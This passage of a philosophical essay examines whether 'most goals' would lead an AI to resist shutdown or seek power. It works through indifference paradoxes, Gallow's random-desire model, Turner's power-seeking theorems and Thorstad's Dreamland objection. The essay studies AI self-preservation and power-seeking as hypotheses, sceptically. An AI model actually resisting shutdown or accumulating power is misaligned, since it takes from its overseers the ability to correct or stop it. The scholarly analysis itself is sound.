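Norton therefore considers pairs of descriptions that match exactly. Suppose a glass holds a mixture of water and wine, and we know only that the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water is then also between 1/2 and 2, so exchanging the words "water" and "wine" gives the same problem again, and nothing could justify choosing one ratio over the other. Yet an even spread over the first ratio gives a probability of 1/3 that there is less water than wine, and an even spread over the second gives 2/3. The log-uniform distribution treats the two ratios alike and gives the sensible answer of 1/2.

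In this case the symmetry rules out the even spread but still leaves usable distributions. Jaynes admitted that the wine-and-water problem might have none. In the version he discussed, we know only that the mixture is at least half wine, and he thought this might be too little information for any distribution to stay the same under every transformation that leaves the problem the same.

Norton proves that this can happen, using a quantity *x* about which we know only that it lies between 0 and 1. We could instead describe it by *y* = 1 − *x*, or by *z* = 1 − √(2*x* − *x*²). Both also run from 0 to 1, and the formula that converts *x* to either one also converts it back. If we know nothing else, *x*, *y* and *z* should all have the same distribution.

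*x* is below 0.2 exactly when *y* is above 0.8. Since *y* has the same distribution as *x*, the probability that *x* is below 0.2 equals the probability that *x* is above 0.8. But *x* is also below 0.2 exactly when *z* is above 0.4, so the probability that *x* is below 0.2 must also equal the probability that *x* is above 0.4. So *x* is as likely to be above 0.8 as above 0.4, which leaves no probability for values between 0.4 and 0.8. We can repeat the argument with other numbers in place of 0.2 until we have removed the probability from the whole range, so no distribution can meet both conditions.

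If we have a reason to treat *x* as the natural quantity and *z* as contrived, we know more about *x* than its range. Norton adds that if one description is better for a reason we don't know, the paradox returns, because we can't act on that reason. The same problem arises for *v*, the utility of complying in the shutdown example, if we know only that it lies between 0 and 1.

### Huemer's order of explanation

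Huemer (2009) proposes in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* that we apply the principle to the possibilities that explain the others. Suppose someone draws a red, blue or green marble from a bag, then switches a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. We could give "on" and "off" a probability of 1/2 each, or give each colour a probability of 1/3. The colour of the marble explains the state of the lamp, so on Huemer's proposal each colour gets 1/3 and the lamp is on with probability 1/3. Causes come before their effects in Huemer's order of explanation, earlier events before later ones, and parts before wholes.

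Huemer's rule can also choose between two continuous scales. Suppose Sue drives 100 miles in between one and two hours, so her average speed is between 50 and 100 miles per hour. The probability that the trip took at most an hour and a half is 1/2 if we spread probability evenly over duration, but 2/3 if we spread it evenly over speed, since a trip that short requires an average of at least 66.7 miles per hour. Huemer's answer is 2/3, because Sue's speed determined how long the trip took and the rule therefore selects speed.

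However, speed has causes too. Air resistance makes the engine power a car needs rise roughly with the cube of its speed. If we spread probability evenly over power, the answer becomes about 0.80. Huemer says we should use the most basic level of explanation we know of, so our answer can change when we think of a further cause. He accepts that scientific discoveries, such as the discovery that atoms have parts, would require such changes.

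If Huemer is right, we also have a principled reason to prefer Carnap's treatment of the urn to Keynes's. Imagine an unfamiliar process that produces either A or B each time, with some fixed chance of A. The chance explains the results, so we spread probability evenly over chances from 0 to 1. After *i* results of A in a row, the probability of another is (*i* + 1)/(*i* + 2), which is 99 per cent after 98 of them. But this requires chances to be real and to explain what happens. David Lewis thought that laws of nature merely summarise events. On that view, events come before laws in the order of explanation, so every sequence of results is equally likely, and we again learn nothing about the future from the past. We therefore can't apply the rule without an order of explanation, and philosophers disagree about what that order is.

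Even when we agree on the order, we may disagree about how to divide the possibilities at the basic level, as we could with the colours in the book-cover problem. Huemer notes that if we spread probability evenly over the possible chances of A, a strict law under which A *must* occur gets a probability of zero. To correct this, we could give strict laws and chancy laws a probability of 1/2 each. A single A then raises the probability of another to 83 per cent, instead of the earlier 67, a result Huemer finds "scarcely believable". He suggests adding a third possibility, that no law governs the process and A and B are equally likely each time. Giving each of the three a probability of 1/3 lowers the figure to about 72 per cent.

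Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, makes the same objection with a list of hypotheses less favourable to induction. One hypothesis is that the chance of A stays the same for ever. Another is that it has stayed the same until now but is about to drop to zero. Both fit the results so far equally well. If we also give them equal probability at the start, the probability of another A settles near 1/2 as the run of As grows, instead of approaching 1. Both hypotheses describe the laws that govern the process, so neither is more basic in Huemer's sense.

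Smithson also finds it unclear how the rule applies to the cube factory. Whether the sides explain the volumes or the other way round depends on how the factory makes its cubes, which we don't know. Huemer accepts that in some cases neither description is more basic, and that the probabilities may then be indeterminate. To apply the rule to an AI's goals, we would look to whatever explains why the AI has them.

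### Complete ignorance

Norton thinks these repairs fail in cases of complete ignorance because they all require a probability distribution that represents it, and none does. We can properly give cases equal probability only if we know enough to pick out the right cases. Anyone who can apply one of the repairs has some knowledge of this kind, and so is not completely ignorant. Keynes's rule needs a list of basic cases, Marinoff's solution needs a method of choosing, Jaynes's needs a symmetry, and Huemer's needs a causal or explanatory order.

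Norton proposes giving the same degree of belief, which he calls *I*, to every claim that could be either true or false. In Keynes's example of the man whose country we don't know, "France", "Ireland", "Great Britain" and "the British Isles" all get *I*. Norton argues that if we know nothing about a claim, we would believe it and its negation to the same degree. This removes the contradiction, because listing the countries differently no longer changes any degree of belief.

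But *I* cannot be a probability. Ireland and Great Britain exclude each other, so the probability of the British Isles would have to be the sum of theirs. *I* can equal *I* + *I* only if it is zero, and three probabilities of zero can't add up to 1. Norton's solution therefore means we can no longer calculate with our degrees of belief in the usual way. (Other philosophers keep the numbers but represent ignorance by a set of probability distributions.) In the shutdown example, "the AI will resist" and "the AI will comply" both get *I*, and so does any claim about which range *v* falls in. Someone who knew nothing about what the AI wants would have no grounds for saying it will probably resist.

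## Does the share of goals favouring an action depend on how outcomes are divided?

Norton's way of representing ignorance doesn't give us a share of goals that favour resisting shutdown. To get one, we have to spread probability over goals. So far, the shutdown example has covered only goals that rank successful resistance best and failed resistance worst. But if we don't know what the AI wants, any outcome could be its favourite. The chance that it stays on in its favourite outcome then depends on what we count as a single outcome.

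### Splitting an outcome

Suppose an AI can either let its operators switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others: making paperclips, calculating digits of pi and counting sand. This time, staying on carries no risk of failure. We draw a utility for each of the four outcomes separately from an even spread between 0 and 1, so knowing one utility doesn't help us predict the others. Statisticians call such numbers independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

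Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest utility. Three of them involve staying on, so staying on is best for 3/4 of goals.

Unlike the earlier figure of 80 per cent, the 3/4 here doesn't depend on the scale. If we square all four utilities, the highest is still the highest. Any continuous distribution gives 3/4, as long as we use the same one for every outcome. But we can change the answer by splitting cases, as we could with the colours of the book cover.

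Suppose the AI can choose which of nine messages to leave on its screen as it shuts down. If we count each message as a separate outcome with its own independent utility, there are twelve outcomes, and only three involve staying on. The share of goals that favour staying on falls to 3/12, or 1/4.

The effect is different if a random number generator, rather than the AI, picks the message. The AI then judges shutdown by the average utility of the possible messages. The more messages there are, the closer this average is likely to be to 1/2. With *N* equally likely messages, the share of goals that favour staying on is 7/8 − 1/(8*N*). This is 3/4 for one message, about 0.86 for nine, and close to 7/8 for very many. With very many messages, shutdown is worth almost exactly 1/2, so staying on is best unless all three of its outcomes are worth less than 1/2, which has a probability of 1/8.

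We could also split the outcomes of staying on, since an AI that keeps running for years can't foresee everything that will follow. If chance settles very many details of each of these three outcomes but no details of shutdown, then each of the three is worth about 1/2, while shutdown could be worth anything from 0 to 1. The share of goals that favour staying on then falls to about 1/2.

| How we divide the outcomes | Share of goals that favour staying on |
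|---|---|
| One shutdown outcome, three outcomes of staying on | 3/4 |
| Nine shutdown outcomes that the AI can choose among | 1/4 |
| Very many shutdown outcomes settled by chance | about 7/8 |
| Each outcome of staying on split into very many settled by chance | about 1/2 |

When chance is involved, the share of goals favouring an action again depends on the scale used for utility. Squaring every utility lowers the average from 1/2 to 1/3 and the share in the third row from 7/8 to about 0.81.

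### The assumption of independence

Many goals don't depend on which message is on the screen. An AI whose only goal is paperclips would give all nine messages the same utility. If this were true of every goal, the nine utilities would be a single number, and the share would return to 3/4, whether the AI or a random number generator picked the message.

There are also cases in between. Suppose the AI's goal gives all nine messages the same utility with probability *p*, and otherwise gives them independent utilities. The correlation between the utilities of any two messages is then *p*, and the share of goals that favour staying on is 1/4 + *p*/2. This share rises from 1/4 when the utilities are independent to 3/4 when they are always the same. So splitting an outcome changes the share if we also assume that the new outcomes have independent utilities, but not by itself.

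Assuming that the nine messages have independent utilities amounts to a strong opinion about the AI's goals. Under that assumption, the best of them has an average utility of 0.9, whereas shutdown treated as one outcome has an average utility of 0.5. Someone who knows nothing about what the AI wants has no reason to be so confident that it would like some version of shutdown.

Giving similar outcomes the same utility doesn't avoid the problem, because we would have to decide which outcomes are similar. An AI might care a great deal whether its operators save or erase its memory when they switch it off. The three outcomes of staying on could be making paperclips out of steel, brass and plastic. If these three have the same utility under every goal, staying on is best for only half of goals. To get 3/4, we have to treat the three outcomes of staying on as distinct and the nine messages as trivial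 variations.

### Gallow's random desires

Gallow tests instrumental convergence with a more general model of this kind. A goal assigns a number to each "world", meaning a way that everything could turn out as far as the agent knows. Gallow assumes that there are finitely many worlds, and calls the agent's desires "sampled randomly" if our probabilities meet three conditions:

- We expect the agent to value every world equally on average.
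- The probabilities are symmetric around that average, so a world is as likely to be better than average by a given amount as worse by the same amount.
- The utilities of different worlds are independent.

A further condition makes the distribution continuous, which rules out ties. Gallow calls the desires "sampled normally" if the utilities are also i.i.d. and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The even spread from 0 to 1 in our example meets the conditions for random sampling but not for normal sampling.

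Gallow chose these conditions to avoid favouring some kinds of desire over others, in keeping with the orthogonality thesis. However, they rule out many of the goals that people use to illustrate that thesis. An agent that wants only paperclips gives the same utility to any two worlds with equally many paperclips, but when utilities are independent and continuous, the probability that two given worlds have the same utility is zero. Any continuous distribution gives each individual goal a probability of zero, but this one also gives a probability of zero to the whole class of goals that assign the same utility to at least two worlds. If the worlds are detailed enough, this class includes Bostrom's agents that want only to make paperclips, calculate pi or count sand.

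The model also depends on whether a world includes the act that led to it. In what Gallow calls a "small world" decision, two acts could lead to the same world. In a "grand world" decision, every world includes the agent's choice, so no world can follow from more than one act.

Suppose an agent can choose outcome X, choose outcome Y, or toss a fair coin to decide between them. In a small-world decision, where X and Y are the only outcomes, no goal makes tossing the coin better than both other acts, because the agent could choose whichever outcome it prefers. In a grand-world decision, getting X by choice and getting X by a coin toss are different worlds. The coin toss can then be best, for example if the agent enjoys the suspense. If desires are sampled from a normal distribution, the coin toss is best for about 30 per cent of goals.

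Gallow thinks we should use grand worlds because real agents can care about how they get what they want. An agent that loves calculating pi might not want to stop in order to seize humanity's resources, even if it would calculate faster afterwards. This is a good reason to allow for such goals, but the 30 per cent figure requires the stronger assumption that how much an agent likes getting X by choice is independent of how much it likes getting X by a coin toss.

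### What survives when we split the worlds?

Gallow proves five propositions with this model. The first, discussed earlier, is that if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many goals favour each one. The second is that, for any act in a grand-world decision, infinitely many goals make it better than all the others. One such goal assigns a utility of 1 to every world in which the agent performs the act and 0 to every other world. Both propositions remain true if we split the worlds further, but neither specifies what share of goals favours an act.

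According to Proposition 3, if desires are sampled randomly, then for any two acts, half of goals favour the first over the second. Every goal has a reverse, in which a world that was better than average by some amount is worse than average by the same amount. The reversed goal is just as probable as the original, and it reverses the agent's preference between the acts. This argument works for any number of worlds, so splitting them makes no difference. The worlds' utilities don't need to be independent, as long as reversing them all together leaves their distribution unchanged.

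The result requires the distribution of utilities to be symmetric, and whether it is symmetric depends on the scale. If the utilities are the squares of numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1, an act with one certain outcome beats an act with very many equally likely outcomes for only about 42 per cent of goals.

Proposition 3 is consistent with the figure of 3/4 in our shutdown example because it compares only two acts at a time. Compared separately with making paperclips, calculating pi and counting sand, shutting down is better for half of goals each time. It is better than all three, and so the best act overall, for only 1/4 of goals. One of the other acts is best for the remaining 3/4.

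According to Proposition 4, if desires are sampled normally, then the less an act in a grand-world decision leaves to chance, the more likely it is to be best overall. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by its magnitude, which is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of the worlds it could lead to. An act with one certain outcome has a magnitude of 1. An act with two equally likely outcomes has a magnitude of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.707.

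The higher an act's magnitude, the more its expected utility varies from goal to goal, because averaging over several worlds tends to cancel out the extremes. The certain act is therefore more likely to be very good and also more likely to be very bad. These effects balance when there are only two acts, as Proposition 3 implies, but with three or more, being very good matters more, because an act has to beat several others to be the best.

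Splitting a world can reverse the ranking. Suppose an agent can choose between an act with one certain outcome and two acts that each have two equally likely outcomes. The certain act is best for about 37 per cent of goals, and each of the others for about 32 per cent. But if we describe the certain act's outcome in more detail, for example by including the results of two coin tosses in another city, the act leads to four equally likely worlds and its magnitude falls to √(4 × 0.25²), or 0.5. It is then best for only about 30 per cent of goals, and each of the others for about 35 per cent.

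If we include the coin tosses in the outcomes of all three acts, every magnitude falls by half and the ranking stays the same. The problem arises when we describe some outcomes in more detail than others. To avoid it by describing every world completely, we would have to know how many complete worlds each act could lead to, because an act with *M* equally likely worlds has a magnitude of 1/√*M*. If some details of those worlds vary continuously, we would also have to decide how finely to divide them, as with the colours of light.

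By Proposition 5, if desires are sampled randomly, every act in a grand-world decision with *n* acts has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being best. This is because an act beats any given rival for half of goals, and beating some rivals doesn't make it less likely to beat another. The minimum is 1/4 with three acts and 1/8 with four.

Splitting worlds can't push an act's share of goals below this minimum. In our shutdown example, which has four acts, the share of goals that favour shutdown falls towards Gallow's minimum of 1/8 as chance picks among more and more messages. But splitting *acts* lowers the minimum itself. When the AI can choose among nine messages, there are twelve acts, and the minimum for each is 1/2,048.

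### Gallow's three biases

Gallow concludes that random desires lead to biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires, and keeping more choices open. Gallow uses "bias" to mean only that an act is more likely to be best than it would be if all the available acts were equally likely to be best. Such an act can still be unlikely to be best, just as someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034 but very unlikely to say either.

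The first bias, from Proposition 4, doesn't clearly support Bostrom's list of convergent means. An agent that makes itself smarter may leave more to chance, because it can't easily predict what it will do afterwards. Even staying alive could leave more to chance than dying if the agent is likely to do unusual and disruptive things. In the forum discussion of Gallow's draft, one reader suggested that an agent might get rid of other agents to make the world more predictable. Gallow replied that a plan to get rid of humans might depend on how humans reacted, which would be hard to predict.

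To explain the second bias, Gallow considers an agent that can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change its desires so that it will choose *a*. If it cares only about whether it gets *a* or *b*, it never has a reason to change. If it prefers *b*, it should keep its desires, and if it prefers *a*, it will get *a* either way. If it might also care about whether its desires change, there are three outcomes: keeping its desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, or changing them and getting *a*. With i.i.d. utilities, keeping its desires is best for 2/3 of goals. But suppose the agent can choose among four new sets of desires, each of which would make it choose *a*. If we count these as separate outcomes, only two of the six outcomes involve keeping its desires, and the share falls to 1/3. Gallow accepts that the result depends on the ways the agent could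 change its desires.

The third bias appears in a game that Gallow calls Take or Wait. Each day, the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are ten prizes, and the agent must take the last one if it gets that far. If the prizes' utilities are i.i.d., the first prize is the best of the ten for 1/10 of goals, so the other 9/10 favour waiting on the first day.

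Gallow shows that the bias arises whichever of two theories of planning the agent follows. A "resolute" agent chooses a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, and nine of the ten plans begin with waiting. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will choose later, so it compares the first prize with the best of the others. The bias is the same size for both kinds of agent in this game, though it needn't be in every game.

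When programmers replaced a chess program's evaluation of positions with random numbers, versions that looked further ahead still beat versions that looked less far. The deeper-searching versions tended to choose moves that left them with more legal moves later, because a larger set of positions is more likely to include one with a very high random value.

The rules of chess determine which positions are different, but no rule determines which prizes count as different outcomes. Suppose the first prize comes in 27 colours and the agent can choose among them, while each of the other prizes comes in only one. If we give every colour an independent utility, only 9 of the 36 outcomes require waiting, and the share of goals that favour waiting falls from 9/10 to 1/4. The agent is still biased towards having more outcomes to choose from, but now it gets more by taking the first prize.

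Even if we agree on how to count choices, keeping more of them open can mean a greater risk of death. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many plans begin with Russian roulette. Other things being equal, a resolute agent with normally sampled desires is therefore much more likely to play. Getting rid of humans might not give an agent more choices, since living alongside other agents can force it to make more decisions.

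Gallow therefore thinks the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's conclusion that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic. Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent means, but doubts how much it lets us predict.

### Objections to Gallow's model

Some readers of Gallow's draft agreed with its conclusion but not with its model. One commenter in the forum discussion objected that we should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly, which the independence condition rules out. Another suggested a Gaussian process, a way of generating random functions in which the values at nearby points are correlated. A third reader suspected that no distribution could meet Gallow's conditions if there were infinitely many worlds. Gallow's own model has only finitely many, so we can meet the conditions by drawing each utility separately from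 the same bell curve.

Gallow answered some of the criticism in comments collected in *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*. Gallow argued that the model's assumptions about rationality are standard, so critics should object to how it spreads probability over desires and say which distribution they would use instead. Gallow said that the model's distribution was the most natural one available, and that the aim had been to be charitable to the instrumental convergence thesis. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says that most goals favour seeking power, since they need a measure too. But what looks natural depends on the list of worlds we start with. A distribution that treats the twelve outcomes in our shutdown example alike doesn't treat the original four alike.

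Jeremy Gillen raised a different objection in the same exchange. He argued that instrumental convergence is about putting oneself in a better position to pursue one's goals later, so we should ask which *first* actions most goals favour, whereas Proposition 3 compares one complete sequence of actions with another. Gillen described an AI that acts a million times in a world represented by a thousand numbers. It can make small changes to these numbers, or first improve its technology and then make larger changes. If we compare any sequence that begins with improving technology with any that doesn't, only half of goals favour the first. Yet almost all of the *best* sequences could still begin with improving technology.

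Gallow had replied to an earlier version of this example that two biases would have opposite effects. More plans might begin with gaining power, but those plans might also leave more to chance, and Gallow didn't know which effect would be larger. Gillen then changed the example so that neither bias would apply. In the new version, the AI knows exactly what each action will do, and improving technology doesn't change how many actions it can choose from.

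Gillen is right about Proposition 3, for the same reason that staying on can be best for 3/4 of goals even though each way of staying on beats shutdown for only half of them. But in the revised example, each action begins the same number of sequences. If every sequence led to a different outcome, and the utilities of those outcomes were i.i.d., every first action would be equally likely to be best. The AI has a reason to improve its technology only if similar states have similar utilities under its goals, as they would under the Gaussian process that Gillen also suggested. Gillen acknowledged that the result depends a little on how we set up the distribution over desires.

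The share of goals favouring an action can depend heavily on whether we assume that the utilities of outcomes are independent. Suppose small changes allow an AI to move some quantity to −1 or 1, while better technology allows it to move the quantity to −10 or 10 instead. If the four outcomes have i.i.d. utilities, half of goals favour the technology. If the AI's utility always rises or always falls along the scale, one of the extremes is best, so every goal favours the technology. (This ignores what the AI must give up to get it.) Assuming independence lowers the share in this example, but in our shutdown example it could either raise or lower the share of goals that favour staying on. We therefore can't correct for the assumption by always adjusting the share in the same direction.

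### Counting every history as an outcome

The most extreme way to split outcomes is to count every complete history of the agent's actions as a separate outcome. For example, an AI might have a panel with one red, one blue, one green and one yellow button, and press three buttons in turn, with repeats allowed. If the first press is red, the panel goes dark and later presses have no effect. Otherwise, the panel stays on, even if a later press is red, and its screen shows the colour of each button as the AI presses it.

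If the AI's goal depends only on the last thing the screen shows, the five possible outcomes are darkness and the four colours. With i.i.d. utilities, 1/5 of goals favour switching the panel off. If the goal depends on everything the screen shows, there is still only one dark outcome but 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 sequences of colours, so only 1/49 of goals favour switching off.

Now suppose that the goal depends on every button the AI presses, even when the panel is dark. After switching the panel off, the AI can press the buttons in 16 ways, so 16 of the 64 complete histories begin with red. A quarter of goals therefore favour switching off, the same share as for each of the other three first presses.

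| What the goal depends on | Outcomes with the panel off | Outcomes with it on | Share favouring switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last thing on the screen | 1 | 4 | 1/5 |
| Everything on the screen | 1 | 48 | 1/49 |
| Every button press | 16 | 48 | 1/4 |

With ten presses instead of three, the middle row changes to about one in 786,000, while the other two rows stay the same. Giving the AI more time can therefore make the case for keeping the panel on look overwhelming, but only if its goal depends on the whole sequence of colours and not on presses that have no effect.

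The result in the last row holds more generally. With *k* actions at each of *T* steps, there are *k*ᵀ complete histories, and *k*ᵀ⁻¹ of them begin with any given action. Each first action is therefore best for 1/*k* of goals, however long the agent keeps acting. Most goals in the panel example still favour keeping it on, but only because three of the four buttons do so. If three buttons switched it off, most goals would favour switching it off. Pressing one button doesn't help the agent achieve anything else, and the best behaviour for a typical goal would look like pressing buttons at random.

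Even if it seems absurd for an AI to care which buttons it presses on a dead panel, we could get the same result by adding a log that records every press and counting the log as part of the outcome. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Alexander Turner, who has proved several theorems about what most goals favour, quotes a critic who makes a similar objection. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions.) The critic argues that an arbitrary choice about what to include in a state can "unroll" the model into a tree that branches equally at every point, so that all the states give the agent equal power. Turner also considers the reverse problem, in which what looks like one state is really a million states that seem similar to us. Most goals would then favour going to those states.

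Turner once accepted this objection but now rejects it. Turner thinks the right model depends on how the agent is built and how its task works, just as it does for a program that plays Pac-Man. If an AI can't detect the log, for example, we have no reason to let its goal depend on what the log contains. This reply works best when we know how the AI is built, but people who make claims about what most goals favour often want to predict the behaviour of systems that nobody has built yet.

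Even a fixed list of states doesn't determine how their utilities are related. A Pac-Man program may need to distinguish two positions that differ by a single dot, because the dot affects what it should do next, but its utilities for the two positions need not be independent.

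## Do the power-seeking theorems avoid choosing a distribution over goals?

All the shares of goals calculated so far depended on a probability distribution for utilities, and most also assumed that different outcomes have independent utilities. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to avoid both. They start with a goal and count how many ways of swapping its utilities between outcomes would favour each action. In environments with certain symmetries, at least as many of these swaps favour keeping options open as favour the alternative, whichever goal they start with. "Most goals" then seems to have a meaning that doesn't depend on the choice of distribution.

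### Rewards, visits and power

The theorems use a Markov decision process with finitely many states, in which the agent always knows which state it is in. A goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. The agent receives that number for each step it spends in the state, and later rewards may count for less. If the discount rate γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts 0.9 times as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away counts 0.81 times as much.

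In the paper's main example, the agent begins in a start state and has three choices:

- It can shut down, which is permanent.
- It can go left, into a room with an entrance, a top corner and a bottom corner. It can stay in the bottom corner, but whenever it visits the top corner it must go to the bottom one on the next step.
- It can go right, into a room with the same layout, except that it can stay in either corner.

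It can't return to the start or to an entrance. There are eight states in all.

Turner and colleagues describe each course of action by its discounted visits, a list of how often the agent is in each state, with later visits counting for less. If γ is 0.9 and the agent shuts down immediately, the start gets 1 visit and shutdown gets 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ..., which adds up to 9. If it goes to the top right corner and stays there, the start gets 1, the right entrance 0.9 and the corner 8.1. To find out how good a course of action is for some goal, we multiply each state's visits by the reward that goal gives it and add up the results. The lists of visits depend only on the environment, so we can compare the options that two actions leave open without knowing what the agent wants.

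They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)],

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the total discounted reward from the best course of action starting there, and E is the average over some distribution of reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward that the agent gets just for starting in *s*, and the fraction in front turns a total into an average per step.

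Suppose we draw each state's reward independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The bottom right corner has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws, because the agent can settle in whichever corner is better. The bottom left corner's power approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1. This is lower than 2/3 because the agent can spend only every other step in the top left corner.

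These figures depend on the distribution. If we were certain that the agent wanted only to be shut down, shutdown would have the most power of any state. The action that leads to more power is also not always the best one for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which, with the same even spread of rewards, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The second action is best for 2/3 of goals and the first for 1/3. Power measures how well the agent can do on average across goals, so a state can have high power even when going there is not the best choice for most goals.

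### Counting permutations

Turner and colleagues permute the rewards to get a result that doesn't depend on the distribution. Suppose a goal gives shutdown a reward of 1 and every other state 0. Moving the 1 to each state in turn gives eight goals, including the original. These make up the original goal's orbit, the set of all goals we can make by changing which state gets which reward. Suppose also that the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run.

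| State with the reward of 1 | Number of goals | Best first move |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1 | Shut down |
| Top or bottom left corner | 2 | Go left |
| Top or bottom right corner | 2 | Go right |
| Start or either entrance | 3 | All three are equally good |

One goal in the orbit favours shutting down, and four favour staying on.

Shutdown also loses if we start with a more complicated goal. If shutdown is strictly the best choice for a goal, swapping shutdown's reward with the top right corner's makes it best to go right and stay in that corner. The same swap works with the bottom right and bottom left corners, where the agent can also stay. So every goal that favours shutting down has three partners that favour staying on, and no two such goals share a partner. Shutdown can therefore be strictly best for at most a quarter of any orbit.

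The definition of "most" that Turner and colleagues use is weaker than this. Action A is at least as good as action B for most goals if, for every reward function *R*,

(number of goals in the orbit of *R* that favour A) ≥ (number that favour B).

This allows a tie. (The full definition permutes a probability distribution over goals, and a single known goal is the special case in which that goal has probability 1.)

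They also prove that going right is at least as good as going left in this sense, whatever the discount rate. The agent can do everything in the right room that it can do in the left one, and can also stay in the top corner. So whenever a goal favours going left, exchanging the rewards of the two rooms produces a goal that favours going right. The reverse isn't always true. Suppose the top right corner has a reward of 10, the bottom left corner has 6, and every other state has 0. In the long run, the agent can average 10 on the right and 6 on the left. If we exchange the rewards of the two rooms, the 10 moves to the top left corner, where the agent can spend only every other step. It can now average only 5 on the left, but 6 on the right by staying in the bottom corner, so going right is still better.

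In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended this argument to agents that don't choose optimally. They permuted the parameters of whatever procedure an agent uses to make decisions. If every parameter setting that leads to A has *n* permutations of its own that lead to B, then each orbit contains at least *n* times as many settings that lead to B as settings that lead to A.

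The result about shutdown requires an agent that cares about its long-run average reward. Thorstad presents it as holding for any discount rate, but discounting can reverse it. For example, a goal that gives one state a reward of 0 and every other state 1 has eight permutations. Shutting down beats going left under two of them, with the 0 at the left entrance or in the bottom left corner. Going left beats shutting down under only one, with the 0 at shutdown. The left room doesn't contain a copy of shutdown, because the agent has to pass through the entrance first. When neither action's options contain a copy of the other's, the theorem doesn't rank them. Tarsney argues more generally that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, so convergence doesn't help us predict what the agent will do.

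Most goals favour avoiding shutdown because it is a single state, and the same theorem applies to any other single state where the agent could stay. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. Most goals favour ending up somewhere else, because there are many other places to be. The robot can pass through the centre on its way, whereas an agent that enters shutdown can never reach any other state.

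### What the permutations leave out

This method avoids some of the problems with earlier models. In those models, squaring every utility could change the share of goals that favoured an action when chance was involved. Here, squaring every reward produces another reward function, which the theorem already covers. An earlier version of the theorems assumed i.i.d. rewards, but the orbit version applies to any symmetric distribution over goals, even if the rewards aren't independent. For example, the distribution could pick a single state at random and reward only that state.

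But we still have to decide how much weight each permutation gets. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their use of "most" gives every member of an orbit equal weight, and that some members may be more likely than others. Equal weight is harmless for counting permutations, but using it to predict what an agent will do amounts to applying the principle of indifference within each orbit. They come close to doing this when they write that "in the absence of prior information", we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power under the theorem's conditions. They add that we do have prior information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

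The method also needs a fixed list of states whose rewards we may swap. Suppose a goal rewards each state by the number of paperclips in it. Most permutations of this goal give high rewards to some states with few paperclips and low rewards to some with many, in no pattern describable in terms of paperclips. The theorem counts each of these permutations the same as the original goal.

The count, even if we accept it, is about avoiding shutdown rather than taking over the world. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would also accumulate resources, "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Thorstad replies that power in their sense is only the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wanted to benefit humanity or save the whales would seek it too. The theorems also suggest that a robot in a room with a vase will tend not to break the vase immediately,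 because breaking it would reduce the robot's options.

### Dreamland

Thorstad's Dreamland problem changes the list of states. It keeps the two rooms but replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland.

Suppose Dreamland has 93 states and the agent can stay in any of them. The start and the two rooms bring the total to 100 states. If a goal rewards only one state, 93 of its 100 permutations favour entering Dreamland, four favour entering one of the rooms, and three favour neither. More complicated goals give similar results. In the long run, the only alternatives to Dreamland's 93 states are the four corners of the rooms, so Dreamland is best or tied for best under at least 93/97 (about 96 per cent) of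 the permutations of any goal. Dreamland also contains a copy of each room, so the theorem's result in favour of Dreamland holds at every discount rate.

The reasoning that implied most agents would avoid shutdown now implies that most would count sheep for ever. We have reversed the result by adding states that hardly seem to matter, as we did with the messages in the earlier shutdown example.

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues face a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then the danger would be easy to remove, because developers could teach their agents about Dreamland. A danger that is so easy to remove would not support the argument that AI threatens humanity's survival.

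Building Dreamland might be harder than this suggests. In the model, nobody can disturb the agent once it is there, but a real Dreamland would run on a computer that people could switch off. An agent that wanted to count sheep forever might have reason to secure the computer before entering. This is a problem for the proposed remedy, but it doesn't explain why adding harmless states should change what we believe about agents that have no Dreamland to enter.

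Alternatively, Turner and colleagues could say that a sophisticated agent would recognise that counting one sheep is much like counting another, and so would value all of Dreamland's states about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response, but points out that it gives up the counting argument. If the agent treats a huge network of states much as it would treat a single shutdown state, we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states. We then can't argue that agents will avoid shutdown on the grounds that it is only one state.

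The best reply is that a model's states should track differences that the agent could care about, so we aren't free to list the states however we like. Turner gives this kind of answer to the objection about splitting states in *MDPs are not subjective*. He accepts that if a Pac-Man program really represented death as "5 googolplex" different states, optimal agents would tend to die immediately. On this view, Dreamland counts as 93 states only if developers build an agent whose goal could distinguish between them.

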